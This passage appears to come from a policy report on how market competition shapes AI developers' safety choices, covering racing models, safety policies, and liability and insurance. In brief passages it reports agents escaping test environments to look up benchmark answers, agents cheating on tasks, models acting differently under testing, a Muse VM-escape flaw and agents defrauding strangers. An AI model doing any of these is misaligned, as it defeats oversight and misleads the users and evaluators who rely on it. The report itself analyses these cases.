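Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that every laboratory has its own computing power, so a newcomer adds to the total. A laboratory chooses how much of that power to spend on making its models more capable. Slower research gives safety work more time, but it also delays the laboratory's income and lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize. With *N* laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least

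*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less income is worth if it arrives a month later. The contest sensitivity *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. If a common rule set the same pace for all the laboratories, they would accept a month of delay if it reduced the hazard by as little as *r*. When they race, *Nr* replaces *r* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its research adds. The rest of the formula comes from the chance to take the prize from the other laboratories.

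With Gan's numbers, a month of delay must reduce the hazard by 5.0 percentage points with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, but by only 0.25 points under a common rule. Gan applies the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. With three laboratories, a common rule would cut that chance to about 6% and lengthen the period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69.

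These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller benefit for a similarly severe slowdown. Gan also leaves customers' benefits out of the laboratories' objectives, so the model cannot show whether the public would want to wait the extra four years.

A single cautious laboratory achieves less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic, finding that if a firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the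 prize, and some may speed up. A voluntary delay like Anthropic's could do some good in both models, but Gan's gives reason to expect much less from it than from a common rule.

Gan's results also show why the effect of a safety standard may depend on competition. Suppose a standard makes each laboratory raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power. If the laboratories are free to race, they put 75% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If the same standard comes with a common limit on research, the chance falls to 4%. Safety spending is the same in both cases, but laboratories that are free to race offset part of the protection by moving faster.

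Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The signatories promised internal controls, external audits and board oversight, but did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such audits can reduce the danger, but they don't slow the race.

Gan finds that laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published whatever they learned about making models more capable, because none could get ahead. Choi and colleagues similarly recommend public support for open-weight models to reduce the advantage of releasing first. In practice, laboratories publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can use the results. Gan's calculation also covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so it omits the harm that people might do with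 an open model.

### Can rivals restrain each other?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-maximizing firms could slow AI development without government intervention. At each moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Society's knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm goes beyond what is safe, both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's improves, with *α* larger than *β*.

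In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant *h* whenever AI is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race because they value the extra growth more than the safety they would gain by keeping pace with safety research. Above the higher cutoff, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even when its rival keeps racing, so a race without any restraint cannot last. Between the cutoffs, either mutual restraint or an endless race can last. If *g* is ½, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At *h* = 0.8, both firms would prefer to hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to.

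This partly supports Huang's view that companies can pause on their own, since a sufficiently dangerous technology can make even selfish firms careful. But the firms must believe it is dangerous. A chief executive who, like Huang, puts the risk at zero has no reason to hold back, even if the true risk is high. And because the firms consider only their own profits, they may race at a level of risk that the public would find unacceptable.

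Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but secrecy makes it harder when the risk is between the cutoffs. If a company can develop better models internally before its rival sees them, it can build a lead before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint in this middle range lasts only if the rival sees new models soon enough. This is an economic reason for the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, who could reveal an internal breakthrough before its commercial release. It is a weaker argument for auditors that companies hire to examine particular products.

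In the baseline model, each of the two firms knows the other's capabilities exactly, and neither can change how fast safety advances. The second assumption would not hold for a developer that contributes most of the world's safety research. Useful evidence would include how long developers use an AI model internally before disclosing it to rivals, and whether they slow down more often when they can verify that others have done so.

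### Everyday failures in a supply chain

Most AI accidents are much smaller than the ones in these races. Tsoy studies failures that harm a firm's reputation or bring a fine, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. The agency is a downstream firm, which adds its own safety training to the provider's.

If the provider uses *y* units of safety data and a firm adds *x* units, the firm's total is

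*S* = *x* + *y*ʰ

where *h* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's product. The firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / *S*ʲ

where *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* measures how expensive the remaining accidents are, and *j* measures how quickly more data prevents them. Each firm buys data until another unit would cost more than it adds to profit.

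Competition raises this spending above the level that would maximize the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can charge less and take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole does not. With *m* firms whose products have a similarity *s* between 0 and 1, a change in cost matters more to each firm than it would to an industry that coordinated its decisions, by a factor of

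(2 + *s*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *s*)

Suppose the products are fairly similar (*s* = 0.8), *j* is 1 and the firms do at least some of their own safety training. Two firms then reach about 1.3 times the amount of training that would maximize industry profit, and five reach about 1.9 times that amount. This seems to support Zuckerberg.

However, the profit-maximizing amount of safety training changes with the number of firms. If nothing else about the market changes, each of the five firms does about 20% less safety training than each of the two. A firm in a crowded market sells less, so it has fewer accidents to prevent and less to gain from preventing them. More competitors therefore make each product less safe and widen the gap between what firms do and what would be most profitable for them together. As the products become more similar, the firms' target for safety training first falls and then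 rises.

The provider may underinvest, because its fees recover only part of the benefit. If *h* is ½ and the provider charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as its customers, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still do some of their own training. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when it charges subscriptions than when it charges per token.

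This shortfall doesn't always make the final product less safe. Suppose each firm wants a total of 100 units of safety training and the provider contributes 40, so the firm adds the other 60. If a regulator makes the provider raise its contribution to 70, the firm adds only 30, and the product is as safe as before. The rule may still save money, because the provider does once what several firms would otherwise do separately. But the product becomes safer only if the provider's contribution exceeds 100. A minimum for the finished product works more directly, because a requirement of 120 raises the total to 120 whoever does the training.

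The same reasoning applies to subsidies. As long as the firms do some of the training themselves, subsidizing their safety data makes the product safer, while subsidizing the provider mainly shifts work from the firms to the provider. If the provider already does so much that the firms add nothing, the provider is the one to subsidize. A government that subsidizes the wrong company could spend a lot of money without preventing any accidents.

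Minimum levels never reduce total safety training in Tsoy's model, as long as the companies stay in the market. But weak rules can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model, which has one provider and one firm. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the two models treat the costs of safety, competition and bargaining.

The assumption most likely to fail is that more safety training never makes the product less useful. The blocks that send some Fable 5 users to a weaker model show that a safeguard can make a product less useful to its buyers. Tsoy also assumes that the downstream firms pay for accidents and are all alike. We could test Tsoy's economic model by comparing accident rates among firms that use the same provider's AI model in markets with few and many competitors. An even more informative test would be whether those firms reduce their own safety work after the provider improves its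 AI model.

### Why the models disagree

The two-developer game can produce either result, depending on what customers reward. In the original version, the fast developer gets 80 of the 100 and the careful one gets 20. Suppose instead that customers can see which product is safer and give the careful developer the 80. Being fast then loses 30 in sales, even if accidents cost the developer nothing. If customers switch less readily and the split is 60 to 40, being fast loses only 10. Easy switching therefore strengthens safety in this version, although it weakened safety in the original. Competition increases the reward for whatever attracts customers, which may be an early release or a reliable product.

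Tsoy's downstream firms compete on reliability because they pay for their own accidents, and because those accidents are frequent and small enough for more training to reduce them predictably. The firms racing to AGI compete on speed, and a catastrophe caused by a careless firm would hurt a careful one just as much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in the real industry. It predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but argues that frontier companies neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes.

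In Gan's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, the chance would fall to 12% if arriving first brought no commercial advantage, and to 33% if the race for the prize continued but each laboratory counted all the danger that its research added. Either change alone would prevent most of the danger, because the two causes reinforce each other. If we average over the order in which we remove the causes, the race for the prize explains about 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule, but only 44% in the scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

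"More competition" also means different things in different models. Bueno de Mesquita et al. divide the industry's resources among more firms, while Gan adds laboratories that bring their own. The model of release timing always has two firms and varies how much the first to release gains. A regulator could make it easier for customers to switch without adding any developers, or add developers without making it easier to switch, and these two policies need not have the same effect on safety.

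The same company may face one kind of competition when it works to prevent bad financial advice to its banking customers, and the other when it considers delaying a model that could help automate AI research. Zuckerberg's argument could therefore be right about preventing bad advice and Amodei's about delaying the model.

Most of these models begin with equal competitors, but AI developers are not equal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that this could matter. Participants in an artificial race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They had much less at stake than companies do, so companies may not behave the same way. But we could check whether developers shorten their testing after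 a rival overtakes them. If they do, the least careful developer may often be one that is trying to catch up, and a rule that covers only the leader would not apply to it.

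## What developers have adopted, delayed and dropped under market pressure

A company may be tempted to loosen its safeguards when a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, even if the company has not fallen behind. OpenAI has had a plan for that case since April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy under which it tests its models for abilities that could cause severe harm.

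### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks whether its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI's own improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

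The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's.

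There is a reasonable argument for this clause. Suppose a filter stops 100 people a year from getting help with a weapon. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no filter, and 80 of the 100 use it instead. OpenAI's filter now stops only 20 people but costs as much as before, and it may cost more if customers tired of wrongly blocked requests also leave. In the earlier notation, the rival's release reduces *b*, the loss the filter spares outsiders, and may increase *r*, the business OpenAI loses to its rivals.

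But several companies can reason this way at once. Suppose three developers each block 90% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a model that blocks 30%. Each of the three could drop to 60%, stay well above the fourth, and conclude that its own change made little difference to the overall risk. Together they would quadruple the share of dangerous requests that get through their models, from 10% to 40%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk prevents this only if the company also considers how others will respond.

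Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the clause came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews would be more direct evidence of competitive pressure than a clause about a hypothetical rival. But OpenAI had automated many of its tests to keep up with more frequent releases, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily worse.

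The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals, but not that it gave in to it. In 2026 the company delayed a model and paused some of its training, although no law required either. It also kept using the Preparedness Framework alongside its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is tied more closely to legal requirements. OpenAI can loosen its voluntary safeguards when a rival is careless, but a legal minimum would still apply.

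### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, originally made no such allowance for rivals. It matched each level of danger in a model with a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The content of this standard was separate from market effects, since the required safeguards depended on the model's danger and not on what competitors did.

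Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, ten months after OpenAI added its clause. Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the original plan had worked. In May 2025 it had unilaterally introduced filters against chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and some companies later built similar filters. This supports Amodei's claim that rivals copy one another's safety practices, although a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by stopping work on a model.

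The filters are also hard to explain with a simple argument from incentives, because they mostly protect people who are not customers. Developers evidently do protect outsiders when they can bear the cost, and Anthropic was not the only company to accept it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

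Other parts of the plan had failed. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, but test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards for future models looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

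The new policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the industry list includes making a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. On its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious research on security, extensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that addresses the gap between the two lists.

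Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed its commitment in anticipation of the problem.

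An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still commit itself to act. The strictest commitments concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
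- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments covers a careless competitor that is only slightly behind, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this is not a commitment. Close competition is also normal, since Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commitments are weakened further because they depend on Anthropic having good evidence about models that its competitors may be keeping secret. Embedded evaluators at every company could help provide that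 evidence.

The revision damaged trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI developers as worthless. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair account of what Anthropic had promised, but if a company can withdraw a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, the promise gives outsiders little protection when they most need it.

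The two lists also show that a company can decide what would be safe without considering the market, and then consider the market when it decides what to do. Anthropic still bases its recommendations for the industry mainly on risk, although it asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. It has made only its own adoption of those recommendations depend on competitors.

### Meta's delay of Muse

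Zuckerberg cites Muse as his example of a company slowing down by itself. Meta launched the agent on 8 September after a delay of several months, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Zuckerberg as saying the delay was "part of our day-to-day work".

Meta did a lot of safety work on its agent. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice president, writes that employees began using the agent in early 2026 and that most of the project's effort went into making it operate more safely. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to be isolated from everyone else's. The agent never receives the user's real passwords, and a separate program that it can't override checks everything it exchanges with the outside world. Meta pays up to $300,000 to people who report security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a hidden instruction that manipulates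 one user's agent.

These measures mainly protect Muse's users and Meta itself. They also helped with marketing, as the title of ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) suggests. Meta gave up months of revenue, but it could sell the result to people who might otherwise hesitate to give an agent access to their email. The delay fits Zuckerberg's theory well, but it is only weak evidence against Amodei's, because Amodei would also expect a company to protect its own customers.

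Meta seems to have been less patient just before the launch. On 27 August its engineers began an urgent effort to fix flaws that could let an agent escape from its virtual machine. At least one flaw could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal databases. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an anonymous Meta source who felt the security teams had to fix the flaws without delaying the launch, and called the results "half-baked protections". This is one person's view, and Koebler notes that last-minute security work is not unusual before a major launch. But Meta executives wrote that the effort lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", which suggests that it continued after Muse was on sale.

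Zuckerberg and the anonymous source could both be right. A company may accept a long delay while a product obviously isn't ready, then resist delaying another week once it has announced a date or prepared its advertising. If so, Meta did delay Muse for safety, but that doesn't show that safety decided the launch date.

By mid-November, people had downloaded Muse, Meta's AI agent, more than 10 million times. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees reported alarming behaviour. One employee had never discussed banking with Muse, but it sent her or him two bank balances in a message about fishing weather. Another got a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she did not recall giving Muse access to. A colleague then found that Muse had permission to read notifications on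 Android phones by default.

Zuckerberg's argument works best for failures of this kind, since the user can see them and knows which company to blame. Even so, the employees could not tell exactly what had gone wrong. They feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts, but it had also invented information about purchases, so it may have made up the bank balances too. The download figure doesn't show that buyers are indifferent to such failures, because the posts were internal and most of the downloads came before Reuters reported on the posts. The number of people who stop using Muse in the following months would be better evidence.

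### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

As a precaution, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training text and simulated practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced on 23 October. It kept the model's general programming skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did not want its own open release to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

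The method suits an open-weight model. Moonshot can do little to stop attackers once they have downloaded Kimi, so it had to reduce the danger before release.

Moonshot measured the effect of its precautions by training a similar version of the model without them. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The precautions therefore removed 9.5 points of a possible 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth, and the released model is still much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

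The commercial cost appears to have been small. In a test of programming agents that Constantin reports, Kimi scored 65.7%, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and well above GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it also overtook GPT-6 Astra and several leading open-weight models on a broad index of ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Some customers may still have lost something useful, because defending software takes many of the same skills as attacking it. Comparing the two versions on defensive work would show how much they lost.

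Moonshot's precaution may also have depended on its rivals' models. Moonshot reported that a competing open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, which is more than the released Kimi solved but less than the unfiltered version would have. If "frontier" means the best that others have already released, Moonshot's limit will rise whenever a competitor publishes a model that is better at hacking. OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness, since both companies measure the harm of a release against what is already available.

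Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. That month the British and American governments had tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found them well below those of the best models. In August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the new model appeared, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. Moonshot had almost certainly filtered its data before China published that draft, but it may have known the proposal was coming. Its decision therefore shows that a developer can adopt this measure in a competitive market, but not that market pressure led Moonshot to do so.

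### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Customers sometimes want fewer safeguards, and the largest customers have the most power to press for this. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The bans protected people who might be surveilled or mistakenly killed by a weapon, but the department, as the buyer, saw them as a defect in the product.

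One can object that elected governments, rather than a private supplier, should decide how their armed forces use a lawful tool. This objection is about who sets the limit, as is Gomez's objection to standards written by the leading developers, and it doesn't settle whether the limit makes anyone safer.

Anthropic could survive the loss of federal business. Its revenue still grew strongly in the third quarter, so most customers evidently did not follow the government, although the company warned investors that some might hold back. A smaller developer that earned half its income from the armed forces might not have been able to refuse.

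Anthropic reacted differently when banks and law firms objected to its 30-day data retention rule, which it replaced within months. The size of these customers explains only part of the difference. Anthropic could leave the data with them and still look for attackers in it, but it could not forbid fully autonomous weapons and also supply them. A developer is more likely to compromise with its customers when another design serves the same purpose, though outsiders then have difficulty telling whether the safeguard has become weaker or merely more convenient.

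### Can buyers see which models are safer?

Customers can reward safer models only if they know which ones are safer. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, including tests of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

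These differences are large enough to matter to a careful buyer. In 1,000 runs of the same scenarios, one would expect Astra to cheat about 8 times and Flash about 628 times. The gap may be smaller in ordinary work, which may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to include them.

Until someone publishes such figures, most customers would struggle to notice the difference. A faked result looks like a real one, and the customer may find out months later or never. Knowing the brand doesn't help much either, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. A customer who had a good experience with Neon and then chose Flash for a routine job would get a very different agent.

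Published tests may not show how a model will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish the two, so a model might behave well in Gray Swan's tests and badly for a customer. A developer could also train its agents on scenarios like the published ones without making them more honest elsewhere. Buyers would learn more if testers changed the scenarios often and checked them against failures in real use.

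The tracker is only a few days old, so it is too early to know whether it will affect sales. Strong sales of Astra, which ranks first, would not show that it had, because customers also choose Astra for its abilities. A better test would follow buyers who use several models through the same service, where switching is easy. If the share of work they give to Flash fell after the results appeared, while Flash's price and abilities stayed the same, the results would be a likely cause. If the share did not change, we would still need to check whether the buyers had seen the results.

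For now, the retention dispute offers some evidence. Those customers reacted strongly to a safeguard because it changed what Anthropic did with their data and forced them to amend their own contracts. Contracts do not normally include cheating rates. Customers may therefore respond faster to the inconvenience of a safety measure than to the danger of going without one, even if they care about both. A large buyer could change this by writing a maximum cheating rate into its contracts and testing for it.

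### Which measures survive competition

The decisions fit a pattern when we ask whom each measure protects and what it costs. Developers readily adopted measures that pleased customers or cost little, and qualified or replaced some of those that cost them customers or time:

| Measure | Whom it mainly protects | Main cost | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and checks in Muse | Users and Meta | Months of delay | Delayed the launch, then rushed the last fixes |
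| Filters against biological and chemical weapons | Outsiders | Money and some blocked requests | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |
| Removal of cyberattack data from Kimi | Outsiders | Some hacking skill | Moonshot adopted it |
| Ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Outsiders | Federal business | Anthropic refused to lift it |
| 30-day data retention | Mostly outsiders | Customers' objections | Anthropic replaced it |
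| Pause until safeguards are adequate | Mostly outsiders | Speed, with no fixed limit | Anthropic made it depend on its rivals |
| Six-week training delay | Mostly outsiders | Speed, at least six weeks | Anthropic adopted it alone |

The ban on certain military uses does not fit a theory in which companies consider only immediate profit. Anthropic may have acted on principle, or to keep employees and other customers who would have objected if it had given in. The table also shows two kinds of delay. Anthropic could estimate how much it would lose from a six-week delay before agreeing to one. A promise to pause until the safeguards are good enough has no fixed end, and the company could lose its whole lead if the research went badly. The risk of an open-ended loss may deter developers more than the loss from any particular week of delay.

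A handful of cases can't prove any of this. Most are decisions the companies chose to announce. Measures that a developer considered and quietly rejected usually leave no public record, so the record may make developers look more careful than they are. The companies also have an interest in how they explain their motives. Zuckerberg's account of Muse supports his case against common rules, while Anthropic's account of its policy supports its case for them.

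Anthropic attributed its revision to competition, ambiguous tests, slow governments and impossible security requirements. Even if that explanation is completely honest, it doesn't show how much competition mattered, because the tests would still have been ambiguous if Anthropic had had no rivals. To measure the effect of competition, we would have to know what Anthropic would have done in a different market.

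In its appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying a dangerous model if it has a clear lead, but makes no such promise if a careless rival is close. Anthropic thus directly admits that competition affects its safety decisions, and outsiders may eventually be able to check this claim. If Anthropic gains a clear lead and still does not delay a model whose risks it can't contain, competition was not what had been stopping it from delaying.

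## Can liability, insurance and subsidies make developers adopt the right measures?

A government can order a developer to install a safeguard, or it can change what the developer gains and loses by leaving it out. Liability makes the developer pay the people it harms. Insurance replaces the risk of those payments with a yearly premium, and a subsidy pays part of the safeguard's cost. These tools leave the choice of measure to the developer, which usually knows its systems better than a regulator.

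### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury decides what reasonable care would have been.

Suppose a model causes outsiders an average of $50 million of harm a year, and a filter costing $10 million would cut this to $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays $50 million without the filter and $30 million with it ($20 million in damages plus $10 million for the filter), so it installs the filter. Under negligence, a court that considers the filter part of reasonable care would make the developer pay $50 million in damages without it and none with it, so the developer again installs it. But if the court doesn't know about such filters, the developer owes no damages either way and saves $10 million by not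 installing one.

Negligence therefore works only as well as the court understands good practice. Strict liability also rewards measures that no judge knows about, and it makes the developer count the remaining $20 million when deciding whether the model is worth selling. But strict liability may also keep useful products off the market, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) says American law almost certainly makes frontier developers liable for some harms already. He would hold a developer responsible if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. He objects to liability for customers' misuse because courts ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and people can misuse intelligence in almost any way imaginable. The victims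 of a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and Ball wants similar treatment for AI. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone company carries whatever its customers say, while a developer can train its model to refuse some requests.

### Harms that are hard to trace or too large to pay for

In November 2025, seven families sued frontier developers, claiming that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) calls the cases some of the earliest tests of liability for harm from AI. The families know which chatbot their relatives used, but a company hacked with the help of AI may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker could have succeeded without it.

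Every such obstacle reduces the developer's incentive to adopt safety measures. Suppose half the victims can identify the model, half of those win or settle, and they recover 60% of their losses. The developer then pays for 15% of the harm it causes. The filter would save the developer only $4.5 million in damages, so the developer won't spend $10 million on it. Competition can make the developer even harder to persuade, as in the two-developer game, where a developer gained by being fast unless an accident cost it at least $300 million.

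Liability may also fall on the wrong company. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent whose lack of safeguards raised concern. A Chinese start-up built it with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. A victim would find it easiest to sue Anthropic, whoever was most at fault. The start-up would then have little reason to add the missing safeguards. Most cases also end in a settlement or dismissal, so few produce a precedent that other developers can follow.

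Courts could make up for victims who never sue by awarding higher damages to those who do, but this makes it more likely that the developer can't pay. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A measure that halves the chance saves society an average of $5 billion a year, but it saves the developer only $250 million, because the developer can't lose more than it owns. If the measure costs $300 million a year, even a court that always awards full damages can't make it profitable. This greatly weakens Zuckerberg's argument that liability gives laboratories a strong reason to prevent harm, at least for the largest harms.

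A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the other frontier developers pay the damages that the developer that caused the harm can't. Five developers of this size could together pay $250 billion, only a quarter of the loss, but each would have a financial reason to watch the others. A careful developer might fairly object to paying for a rival it can't control.

### What an insurer can reward

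Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to pay victims $500 million. To break even, an insurer would charge $10 million a year. If better monitoring halved the chance, the premium could fall to $5 million, so the developer would save money by buying any such monitoring that costs less than $5 million a year.

This requires the insurer to check the monitoring. An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge both the same, so the careful developer saves nothing on its premium. It also has less reason to be careful than before it bought the policy, because the insurer now pays the damages, a problem economists call moral hazard.

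Insurers have good reason to check on safety, because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. LawAI points to car insurers, which offer safety training, use devices that record how people drive and invest in research on headlight design. But car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from. EconoFact reports that insurers often doubt their ability to cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data for predicting them.

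### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover with policies from twenty years ago that covered hacking losses insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

The same thing is happening with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and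 the third removes cover for injury and damage from products and completed work. By August a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more insurers file with state regulators to use the exclusions.

Most insurers had not yet changed their policy wording by September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

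Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, says it launched the first such liability policy in April 2025. It raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026, and FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026) reports that it also extended the cover for autonomous agents. But the law firm Fenwick finds that insurers more often define their AI cover by listing the harms they exclude than the harms they will pay for.

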